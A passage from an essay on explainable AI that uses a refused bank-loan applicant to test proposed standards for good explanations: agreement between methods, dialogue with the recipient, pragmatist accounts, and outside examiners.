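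This standard would rule out the bank's reply A ("Your application did not meet the model's criteria"), which predicts nothing beyond the refusal. It would also rule out a chatbot's story that could equally well be about income or debts. But it doesn't rule out B. The applicant's payslip confirms that her income is below 40, so B passes every test we could give it. The claim that only her income mattered fails, but the bank never made it.

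The pharmacologists could also look for evidence outside their model, whereas our applicant has only the bank's model. Boge and Mosig are writing about science, and they define interpretability by how easily scientists, "but not necessarily" laypeople, can draw inferences. The applicant can test her beliefs about the model only by applying again, unless the bank lets her try out different figures on a web page. Even then, she would have to think of changing the right one.

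### Agreement between methods

Schuster and Boge propose another restriction, which would stop the bank from picking a single row of the table above and ignoring the rest. They borrow a maxim from the biologist Richard Levins, that the "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same explanation, it is less likely to come from a flaw in one of them. In simplified form, they require that

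d(F(z), G(z)) < ε

where z is an input together with its output, F(z) and G(z) are the explanations of it that two methods give, d is the distance between those explanations, and ε is how much disagreement we tolerate. The methods should also give different explanations of clearly different cases, because otherwise they might agree only by always giving the same answer. And each method has to be consistent by itself, with similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases.

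The requirement that similar cases get similar explanations would sometimes count against a correct explanation. Suppose a bank refuses two applicants who both earn 38 and have no guarantor, one with a debt ratio of 0.30 and the other with 0.31. Compared with the approved customer who has no guarantor, SHAP gives the first applicant −1 for income and 0 for debt, because only her income is too low. It gives the second applicant −1/2 for each. Both explanations are correct, but they are very different even though the applicants are almost identical. Schuster and Boge let the context determine how much difference to tolerate, which gives a bank another setting to choose.

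Methods can also disagree because they answer different questions. The two SHAP rows in the table, for example, compare the applicant with different customers. Schuster and Boge recognise this kind of problem and compare only methods with the same explanatory goal. That is sensible, but someone has to set the goal before the comparison begins, and the bank would be happy to do so.

Schuster and Boge admit that methods can also agree and all be wrong. They treat agreement as necessary for trusting an explanation, not as proof that it is correct. If a bank fitted several surrogates to old records in which nobody had a guarantor, all of them would omit guarantors. Even B might pass if every method ranked income first and the bank reported only the top item.

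### Letting the recipient keep asking

A single follow-up question might be enough to discredit B. If the applicant asked, "Would I get the loan if I earned 40?", an honest bank would have to say no. Some researchers therefore treat explaining as a conversation in which both sides help to work out what needs explaining. *Explain with, rather than explain to* (2025) describes how the people who receive an explanation help to shape what they learn.

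Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, also want researchers to study explanations as conversations, and describe three scenarios adapted from earlier studies. Margaret, 72, uses a health-tracking app. When it tells her to discuss something with her doctor, she asks what she said that caused concern. The app replies with a list of figures, including an average blood pressure of 142/91 and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. She reads it twice and never mentions it to her doctor. Kimi, a student, gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same explanation each time, though her mistake is about which term to isolate first. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it reminds him that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. He is satisfied and asks nothing more, but he can't tell whether those preferences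 affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the explanation together afterwards.

All three could have asked another question, but none asked the one they needed. Mathur and Desai suggest that an app could give Margaret the information in smaller steps and invite her to ask about each before going on. This would probably help her but not David, who thinks he has nothing left to ask. They also think that qualities such as likeability and empathy may affect how people receive explanations, and they want evaluations to take the conversation into account. That is reasonable, but a bank that trained its chatbot to score well on likeability might get customers to stop asking questions without helping them understand more.

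Dialogue would rule out a refusal letter that nobody can answer, and it would make A hard to sustain, since almost any applicant would ask which criteria she had failed. But it protects people unequally. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that explanations which don't fit people's needs or social context can reinforce existing inequities. An applicant whose sister is a solicitor may send the bank five good questions, while someone who finds banks intimidating may send none. The right to ask also doesn't guarantee a good answer, particularly from a chatbot that tends to agree with the customer.

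Nyrup has since moved towards this view too. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) describe explaining as an interaction and no longer as a transfer of information. They draw on activity theory, an approach from psychology that studies what people do together, with what tools and under what rules. On the revised account, the quality of an explanation depends on whether it suits the participants' goals, tools and contexts, as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. Their three cases are feature attribution, interface design and a classroom where people learn about AI.

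This would rule out an accurate chart that its readers cannot use. It also makes teaching part of the solution, since someone who has learned how such models work is more likely to know what to ask about them. In a classroom, the teacher and the pupils mostly want the same thing, so it makes sense to judge an explanation by how well it serves their goals. The bank and the applicant are also both participants, but a letter that serves the bank's goal of fewer complaints may not serve hers. Under the 2022 version, an outsider could at least ignore the bank's goal. To keep that advantage, the revised version needs a way to decide whose goals count when participants disagree.

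### The question she doesn't think to ask

Suppose our applicant doesn't know that the bank accepts guarantors. She won't ask about them or look for that box on the bank's web page. If all the bank's methods give the same explanation, that her income was too low, she has no reason to suspect that she is missing anything. Testing, comparing and asking are useful to people who already have some idea of what might be wrong.

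Other people might think of it for her. If each applicant independently had a one in ten chance of asking about guarantors, the chance that at least one would ask in a group of five comparing letters is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real groups are less predictable, and the one person who thought of guarantors might not speak up. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2026) studied how people new to AI made sense of explanations. Those in groups could pool their thinking but depended heavily on social dynamics, while those working alone could concentrate better but had nobody to discuss things with.

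It seems better to give her the answer before she asks. The bank could add a sentence to B: "This is not the only condition you failed, and there is another way to qualify." She would then know what to ask next, and the bank could hardly object that the sentence gives away trade secrets, since it reveals no thresholds. There is some evidence that this works. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people became much better at recognising what they couldn't learn from an explanation after using a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits.

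A bank that profits from her mistake won't add the sentence voluntarily, so someone else has to require it and check that it's there. An outside examiner could give what-if tests to ordinary readers of the bank's letters, and reject any letter whose readers did no better than chance. The examiner would decide what the explanation is for by choosing the questions, and would need access to the model to choose them well. Three yes-or-no conditions produce only eight kinds of applicant, but twenty produce more than a million, so the examiner would also have to select which ones to ask about. Examiners have their own interests too, and a regulator with a long backlog of complaints might, like the bank, be pleased with a letter that stops people from writing in.
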